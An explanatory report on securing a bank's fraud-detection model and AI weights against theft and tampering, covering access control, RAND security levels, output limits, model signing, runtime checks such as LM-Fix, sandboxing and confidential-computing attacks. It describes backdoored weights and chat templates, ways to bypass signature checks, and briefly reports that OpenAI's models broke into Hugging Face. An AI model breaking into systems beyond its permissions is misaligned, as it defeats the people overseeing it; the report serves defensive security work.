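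If the programs share an account, an attacker who takes over any one of them can alter the weights file, so a malicious cheque image can lead to a change that survives a restart. The payment records are still safe from changes, because only the data engineer can write to them. The logs should also be safe, because none of the programs may edit them, but a bank that keeps models and logs in the same storage bucket could easily give the shared account write access to both.

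### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, suggests in a draft that organisations consider "unique, non-shared identities" for training pipelines, inference services and the programs that monitor models. It also proposes limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. On Google's platform, the bank could do this by supplying its own service accounts instead of using the defaults.

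Giving each program its own identity stops an attacker who takes over one program from reaching another program's files. It doesn't help if the programs share something else, such as the writable file that let an attacker with control of one Dialogflow chatbot take over the others.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A token that lasts an hour, if copied at a random moment, will work for another half hour on average, while a key that lasts a year will work for another six months. But an intruder who is still inside the program can keep requesting new tokens from the metadata server, so defenders also have to remove the intruder.

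The same principle applies to people. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. From level three up, nobody has permanent access to the weights, and staff must renew their permissions periodically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that its staff get access to weights only for a limited time.

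### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control assigns permissions to a role, such as "training job", and every person or program with that role gets all of them. Attribute-based access control checks facts about the requester, the asset and the circumstances for each request.

Suppose the bank has ten models, each with the same six identities. If all ten training jobs share one role, the mortgage model's training job can overwrite the fraud model's draft weights. To prevent this kind of access with roles alone, the bank would need 60 roles, one for each identity of each model. Six attribute-based rules could replace those roles, for example "a training job may write draft weights that carry its own project label". A rule could also require that the request come from the production network.

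With attribute-based access control, anyone who can edit the labels can give themselves access, so the labels need as much protection as the permissions. It's also harder for an auditor to find out who can change a particular file, because the answer may depend on the time of day or the network, whereas with roles the auditor can read a list. A sensible compromise is to use roles for the rows of the matrix and attributes to keep projects apart. Anthropic reports using both role-based access and "context-aware" controls.

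Zhang and colleagues define eight roles, from business stakeholder to security engineer, all for people. A company that adopted these roles would still have to write others for the programs that extract features and train models.

### The release service and a second approver

If only the release service can write to the registry, neither a training job nor a thief with a data scientist's credentials can overwrite the live model. The default training account in ModeLeak had no such restriction.

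This design makes the release service the most valuable account in the system, so the bank should keep its code as simple as possible. The release service shouldn't load the models it publishes. If it opened a malicious pickle file to test a draft, the code in the file would gain write access to the whole registry. A separate job that can't write to the registry should run the tests. The release service should also take its own copy of a draft before anyone approves it. Otherwise an attacker could swap the file after approval, much as Unit 42 swapped a model during an upload to Vertex AI.

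Requiring two people to approve a change is meant to stop a single insider or stolen account. At RAND's level three, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and nobody may bypass this with a "force" option or by editing the files directly. xAI's review of Grok's instructions failed because it could be bypassed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected systems, proposes enforcing a two-person rule through software or by splitting a cryptographic secret, so that neither person can act alone. At least one of the two would have to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft also quotes NIST's general advice to rotate these duties, which makes it harder for two people to collude.

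How much a second approver helps depends on how carefully they look. If $p$ is the chance that somebody submits a harmful change in a given year, and $q$ is the chance that the second person approves it, the chance that it goes live is

$$p\cdot q.$$

If the approver catches 19 out of 20 harmful changes, $q$ is 0.05 and the risk falls by 95%. The rule barely reduces the risk if the approver clicks "yes" out of habit, because $q$ is then close to 1.

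Even a careful approver can't judge a model by reading its weights, because a $w$ of 0.75 looks no more suspicious than the correct 1.5. The approver needs to compare the old and new models' decisions on a fixed set of payments, including large ones. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but a harmful change that Claude misses may also get past a busy human who relies on its review.

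### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can limit where a program sends data and how much it sends. If the feature job can connect only to its data store, an attacker who takes over the job can't send payment records or a stolen token to an outside server. Many of the researchers who attacked cloud platforms relied on a connection to an outside server. The attacker could still use the token from inside the job, so this limit works best when the job's account also has few permissions.

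Limits on volume use the size of a large model against the thief. If the weights take up $W$ bytes and at most $r$ bytes can leave per hour, copying them takes

$$t=\frac{W}{r}$$

hours. RAND gives the example of a server that may send out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy. A thief could compress the weights or settle for part of the model, so RAND advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. That still leaves more than 28 years.

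Another of RAND's examples is much weaker. It would allow each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to copy the same model at its reduced size of 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. The example also conflicts with RAND's suggestion that total output stay below 1% of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that limit is 10 gigabytes, and a single researcher could use 12 gigabytes a year.

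None of this protects the bank's toy model. Its five numbers take up about 20 bytes, which would leave in a fifth of a second at RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour. A more realistic fraud model of 10 megabytes would take 25 hours, but preprocessing files, thresholds and access tokens are also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a brief conversation can be enough to give away a valuable technique for training a model. It recommends dividing such knowledge among staff so that few people know all of it.

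Volume limits don't prevent tampering either, because an attacker can change a weight without sending anything out.

Anthropic describes its limits as "preliminary". It expects them eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its system would very probably be caught before finishing. Anthropic also found that to set the limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect problems.

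The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on the output of protected systems. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The size of the limits may explain the disagreement. At level four, RAND proposes capping all output from a protected system at around 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens, and a popular chatbot produces far more. A company could run many protected copies, each with its own allowance, but a thief with access to several could then take a different part of the model from each.

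### Logs that the logged party cannot edit

If a job can add entries to a log but not change or delete them, an intruder who takes over the job can't erase the evidence. RAND requires such logs for all sensitive access to weights from level two up, and at level four it also calls for hardware to protect the logs.

An uneditable log may still contain false entries. Tian's code allegedly recorded normal-looking values at ByteDance, and such a log would have preserved them. The platform should therefore keep its own record of who started a job, what code it ran, and which files it read and wrote. This record must also cover the right events, which Google's logs did not do in the Dialogflow attack.

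### RAND's security levels

RAND based its levels on interviews with 32 experts and on published evidence. Each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of controls on weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant groups of staff only; a log of each access |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only; physical login keys; uneditable logs |
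| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by two people; restricted interfaces; at most 20 people who can copy the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on output |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, except for production use; supervised access for everyone |

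Level two doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. To guard against someone like the person who edited Grok's instructions, a company would need at least some of the controls from level three.

RAND considers only the theft of weights, not tampering. Some of its measures, such as the second approver and the cap on how many people have access, also help against tampering, but others, such as the output limits, help only against theft. A company could follow the weight controls closely and still let a single engineer change a threshold.

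The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the top two. Some thought level three would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level five was not yet possible.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft intended to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND, they aim to protect models from tampering as well as theft.

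The draft would keep weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run there, and nobody could write and run code interactively. AI models that do research would run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. Data transfers above an enclave's output limit would use encrypted physical media. The task force admits that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

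### What governments require

NIST's draft is the most relevant official document for the bank because it covers "predictive AI", which includes models that score or forecast. NIST plans it as an overlay, a set of additions to its general catalogue of security controls. The January 2026 version is an outline for discussion and imposes no obligations. It explains least privilege and preventing exfiltration, but lists restrictions on who may change a system only as a possible addition.

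NIST had planned to publish a full draft for comment by mid-2026. In October, NIST announced a new name for the project in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which listed nothing newer than the January outline.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It leaves the choice of access controls largely to the company. The phrase "third parties", like Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity, fits an intruder better than an employee. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts fraud detection, so Article 15 may not apply to the bank's model.

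The US government relies on voluntary commitments from the largest developers. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, before the January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is reasonable, although her company sells such audits.

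### What laboratories say and what auditors have checked

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common component of twelve companies' safety policies. In one of the more detailed public accounts, Anthropic says an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. It also lists privilege escalation among the six kinds of attack it considered.

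The standard Anthropic was applying excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it. The second approver should still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic didn't promise to stop them. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later version of the policy covers insider threats and recommends RAND's level four to the industry.

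In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework includes encrypted weights, approval by several people and limits on outgoing data, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Nothing OpenAI disclosed about the break-in suggests that the controls on its weights had failed. But a published description of traffic restrictions was poor evidence that every research system restricted traffic well.

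Anthropic holds several security certifications that required outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. The company chooses which systems and controls these audits cover, so a certificate alone doesn't show that anyone tried to access the weights without a second approval. Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of the stricter controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", which an auditor would need to examine.

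Anthropic has since added outside review of its risk reports, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Reviewers may learn a lot about the company's reasoning from a risk report, but they would have to test live accounts to find out who can actually change a model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors of model providers to check the controls on model access and on the integrity of updates.

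The RAND level a laboratory meets isn't public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND rules out from level two.

### Costs and objections

The most common objection to restricting access is that researchers need broad access to experiment. RAND's experts disagreed about this more than almost anything else. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

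RAND proposes giving researchers ways to use a model's weights without reading them. For fine-tuning, a researcher could send inputs to the model and receive its outputs and gradients. Someone who needs more freedom could run any code on a server with limited output, or work in a closed room with no network. At level three, RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the server, 50 to use the room and 20 to copy the weights. It concedes that much existing software for debugging and studying models needs full access and doesn't work with the restricted interfaces.

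This trade-off is much easier if the main worry is tampering, because a tampered copy of the model can't affect the live system unless someone deploys it. The bank's data scientists can change their own copy as much as they like, provided no copy goes live without passing through the release service. Each extra copy still increases the risk of theft.

The serving process has to read the model's weights, but a company can stop it from writing to the stored copy and can limit users to sending inputs and receiving answers. RAND warns that even a narrow interface can leak weights. For example, if a function returns one weight at a time, a thief can call it until they have the whole model. These measures don't help if an attacker takes over the serving process itself.

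Security also costs money and time. RAND's level three calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. Anthropic's security team made up 5.2% of its staff in 2025, just above the percentage threshold. For a company of 100 people, the minimum of 24 would be nearly a quarter of the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said its stricter controls in 2026 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

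Requiring a second approver can also delay an urgent fix. If a faulty fraud model starts refusing every payment overnight, the bank can't wait for two people to approve a replacement. It could let one person restore a previously approved version but require two people to approve anything new. That person should be able to restore only recent versions, because an attacker might otherwise bring back an old model with a known weakness.

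Finally, permissions go out of date as people change teams and projects end, and temporary access stays in place because nobody remembers to remove it. RAND recommends that security teams frequently remove unnecessary permissions from level two up. Permissions that expire unless renewed are safer, because access then ends even if everyone forgets about it.

The bank can measure the problem by comparing the set of permissions an account holds, $G$, with the set $L$ that appears in its logs over, say, 90 days. The unused share is

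$$U=\frac{|G\setminus L|}{|G|}.$$

If a training job holds 40 permissions and uses six, $U$ is 85%. Some of the other 34 may be for rare but necessary tasks, such as a yearly retraining, so the bank shouldn't delete them all automatically. It should start with any that allow writing to live models or choosing another program's account, because an attacker could do the most damage with those.

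## Signing, verification and isolation

An intruder who gets past the bank's access controls may be able to write to the model registry or run code in the serving process. The bank can still try to detect what the intruder changes and limit what the intruder's code can access.

### How model signing works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. The bank could store each file's hash beside it, but an intruder who can overwrite the file could probably overwrite the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem because only someone with the private key can make one, while anyone with the matching public key can check it.

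CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out the procedure for models:

1. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs the list.
3. Before the model loads, a checking program verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk again, and compares the results with the list.
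4. If any hash differs, the check fails and the model should not load.

The bank's current model keeps $w=1.5$ and $b=-4$ in one file, $\mu=100$ and $\sigma=200$ in a second, and $\tau=0.5$ in a third. If the bank signs only the weights, an intruder can raise $\sigma$ to 800 or $\tau$ to 0.9 and the signature check will still pass. Either change causes the bank to accept a payment of 900 euros.

Signing each file separately is better, but an intruder can still mix files from different releases. Suppose an old release measured payments in cents, with $\mu=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=20{,}000$. If the intruder combines that release's preprocessing file with the current weights, both signatures are valid, but the smallest payment the model refuses is now 63,333 euros. CoSAI recommends a single signed list for the whole release, which prevents this.

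*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports the same weakness in releases where the publisher signs some files, such as the weights, but not the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs stops the paper's attack. If a company's threshold is set in another team's application, the company has to sign that configuration too.

Even a complete signature doesn't show that a release is the current one. The earlier version of the bank's model, with $w=1$ and $b=-3$, refused payments of 700 euros or more, while the current one refuses payments of 633 euros or more. An intruder who restores the old release, which still has a valid signature, gets payments between those amounts accepted. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) proposes that the checking program also require a particular model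 name and, where possible, a version, but leaves open how to guarantee that a signed model is recent.

### Adoption of the OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the main open tools for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its software library in April. The signature format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed list that can cover weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format.

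Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to a login. CoSAI favors short-lived certificates because a thief who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. With either method, the bank should let only its release service sign models.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also describes a prototype on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, so publishers don't have to change how they work.

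Signatures are useful only if somebody checks them, and checking has developed more slowly than signing. In July 2026, Kliukovkin, who contributes to the open-source model-serving platform KServe, wrote that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". His proposal to build the check into KServe was still under review. Under his design, a model without a signature must not start, because otherwise an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. The same attacker could still keep the model offline by deleting its signature, a risk Kliukovkin accepts.

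Hashing a model during the download adds so little time that speed is a poor reason to skip the check. In his tests, hashing 140 gigabytes of model data this way added less than 0.1% to the download time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk a second time.

### Provenance records

A valid signature shows that a file is the one that was signed, but not how it was produced. A provenance record is a signed statement of which data and code went into a model and which system built it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA, a framework for such records in ordinary software. SLSA records cover the builder's identity, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the software's dependencies.

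The bank's record for a release would list the training job, the version of its code and the hash of the payment records. If the bank later finds false payment records, it can look up every model that was trained on them. It can also reject any model that didn't come from the approved pipeline.

These measures fail if an intruder controls the training job before anyone signs the model. For example, if the job signs weights that the (A)iSpy extension has corrupted, every later check passes because the signature is valid, but a valid signature does not show that the model is sound. Google (2025) acknowledges this limit in its explanation of model signing, which assumes that the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised".

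For this reason, the training platform should write the provenance record, and the job shouldn't be able to edit it. The platform would still sign bad weights. But a record that listed all the job's software would include the extension, and that entry would give an investigator somewhere to start.

A more demanding check is to repeat a step and compare the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tried this with quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Many people run a compressed copy made by a third party, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. The third party can sign a backdoored copy as easily as a clean one.

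Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. The file format has no field for the software environment, so a perfect record was almost impossible. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

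Without an exact match, an outsider has to judge whether the differences suggest tampering. Liu and Tsai tested statistical checks for this, but the checks failed to detect a targeted edit to a small part of the weights. A bank that checks a model by retraining it faces the same difficulty, because training is usually harder to repeat exactly than compression.

### Checking a model while it runs

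A check that runs only once, when the model loads, misses later changes. On KServe, another program with access to the model's files could change them after the check, and Kliukovkin points out that a serving program that restarts can load them again without another check. Rowhammer changes only the copy of the model in GPU memory, so the stored files still match their hashes.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks a language model while it is running. During deployment, the program gives the model a fixed test input and stores the output of its last layer. Later it gives the model the same input and compares the two outputs. Most changes to a weight spread through the later layers and alter this output.

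The researchers flipped single bits at random, 500,000 times in each of ten models. Longer test inputs use more of each model's weights in ways that show up in the output, but they take longer to process:

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Slowdown if the check follows every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
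| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend a length of 200 tokens. In the text, they report a detection rate of "over 98%" at that length, but the average across their ten models is 94.7%. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. On one Llama model, LM-Fix also detected every version they tried of two targeted attacks, including PrisonBreak.

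After detecting a change, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer. It then narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights and solves linear equations for the original values. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. The repair data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model.

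LM-Fix can also run every few minutes to save time. The paper justifies longer intervals by arguing that Rowhammer attacks are slow, citing the 30 hours per memory bank that GPUHammer needed. GPUThor has since cut a full attack to about a minute on cards without error correction, so operators of those cards should check before releasing each answer.

LM-Fix should also detect the wrong results from GPUBreach's altered arithmetic library, which a hash of the weights in memory would miss, although its repair method couldn't fix the library. But an attacker with GPUBreach's access to memory might also alter the stored reference or the checking program, a case Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test. Keeping the reference and the program on another machine would be safer.

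### Tests on fixed inputs and rare triggers

The bank can test its whole system the same way, by sending known payments through it and comparing the decisions. A test payment of 900 euros would reveal the false scale, the smaller weight and the higher threshold from the earlier example.

Exact scores reveal more than decisions do. A payment of 120 euros scores 0.0208 with the correct scale and 0.0187 with $\sigma=800$. The bank accepts it either way, but the difference in the score reveals the false scale. A payment of exactly 100 euros would not reveal a change to $\sigma$ or $w$, because $z$ is then zero whatever the scale. No score would reveal a change to $\tau$, because the bank applies the threshold after computing the score.

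These tests work poorly against backdoors with rare triggers. If a random input contains the trigger with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ random tests contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a trigger occurs once in a million payments, 1,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and the bank would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. An attacker can easily pick a rarer trigger, such as one exact amount paid to one merchant.

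Comparing exact outputs helps when the backdoor is in the weights, since edited weights usually shift outputs slightly even without the trigger. It doesn't help with a backdoor that stays completely inactive until the trigger appears, such as those in the chat templates Fogel and colleagues tested or in a separate branch of a computation graph. To find those backdoors, the bank has to compare the files themselves with trusted copies.

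### Sandboxing

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. If an attacker takes over the program, the sandbox restricts what they can do, but it doesn't detect the attack.

The bank could run the library that reads cheque images in a sandbox with no network connection, no access to the metadata server and no files except the current image. An attacker who submitted a malicious cheque could still make the library return a false picture, but couldn't steal the payment records or the job's token. The bank could load untrusted pickle files in the same kind of sandbox.

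Sandboxes protect programs from each other only if each program runs in its own, and the Dialogflow chatbots did not. Restrictions on files and network addresses wouldn't have stopped GPUBreach, because it relied on flipping bits in GPU memory.

### Confidential computing

An intruder with root on the host, or the company that owns the machine, can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP runs the customer's program in a protected virtual machine and encrypts that virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software doesn't have. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs extend the protection to models by encrypting the data that travels between the processor and the GPU.

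The hardware also provides attestation, a signed report of which software the virtual machine started with. The bank can store its model encrypted and send the decryption key only if the report matches the software it expects.

According to *CloakLM* (2026), NVIDIA's hardware controls who can read the GPU's memory but leaves the model weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow.

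Confidential computing also does not stop an attacker who is already inside the protected machine. For instance, code in a malicious pickle file can read the decrypted weights. The attestation report stays correct because it describes only what the machine started with.

#### What it costs

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

- Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 GPU processed 4% to 8% less text, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs.
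- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured drops of 15.0% and 17.5% for two models on the same type of GPU. (Their abstract says 17.7% and 21.1%, but those figures divide the loss by the lower speed.)
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with good settings, 30% to 40% with poor ones, and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs.

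Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but their explanation for the spread is convincing. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command to it takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands per token step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands in advance and submitted them together, the slowdown was only 4%. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

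#### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. Intel (2025) acknowledged two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with older DDR4 memory, and then a third, TEE.fail, on servers with current DDR5 memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. It costs less than $1,000, while earlier estimates were around $170,000. The encryption always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled form, and the researchers used these repetitions to work out the secret key that Intel's attestation reports depend on. With that key, they could sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer while running the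 GPU work without protection. A bank that trusted such a report would send its decryption key to the attacker.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that changes data instead of reading it. The researchers built a small device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this because the old data still decrypts correctly. They used the device to interfere with protected machines on Intel and AMD hardware, and on Intel's they could also forge attestation reports. *DDRop* contradicts Asad and Grunseid's paper, published a month earlier, which says the hardware detects replayed data.

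Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for these products, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. That position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers or remote intruders, but it offers little reassurance to a bank that wants protection from the data centre's owner. Chuang and colleagues say some customers now also verify that a server is in a secure location, or accept only specific processors known to be in one.

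Location also matters because an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks a genuine attestation report from a different one, according to research described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

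AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor (the host program that runs them). XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which such a hypervisor disrupts the setup of the memory protections. It can then read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation reports.

The table below assumes that each measure works as designed and that the intruder doesn't have the signing key or control of the checking program.

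| Measure | Altered weight files | Altered feature extraction | Altered memory | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on weights only | Detects at load | Misses | Misses | No protection |
| Signature on the whole release | Detects at load | Detects changes to signed files at load | Misses | No protection |
| Provenance record | Helps trace the cause | Helps trace the cause, if it covers the feature code and data | Misses | No protection |
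| LM-Fix | Detects most changes made after it stored its reference | Misses, unless the test input passes through feature extraction | Detects most flips and repairs small numbers of weights | No protection |
| Tests on fixed inputs | Detect broad changes but usually miss rare triggers | The same, if the tests start from raw inputs | The same, if the bank repeats them | No protection |
| Sandboxing | Stops the confined program from writing to them | Limits a hijacked component, which can still return false features | Blocks ordinary writes to other programs' memory, but not Rowhammer | Limits what the program can read and send out |
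| Confidential computing | Detects them only if attestation or a signature covers the files | The same | Blocks changes by the host's software, but not by code inside the protected machine | Blocks copying by the host's software, but not by code inside the protected machine |
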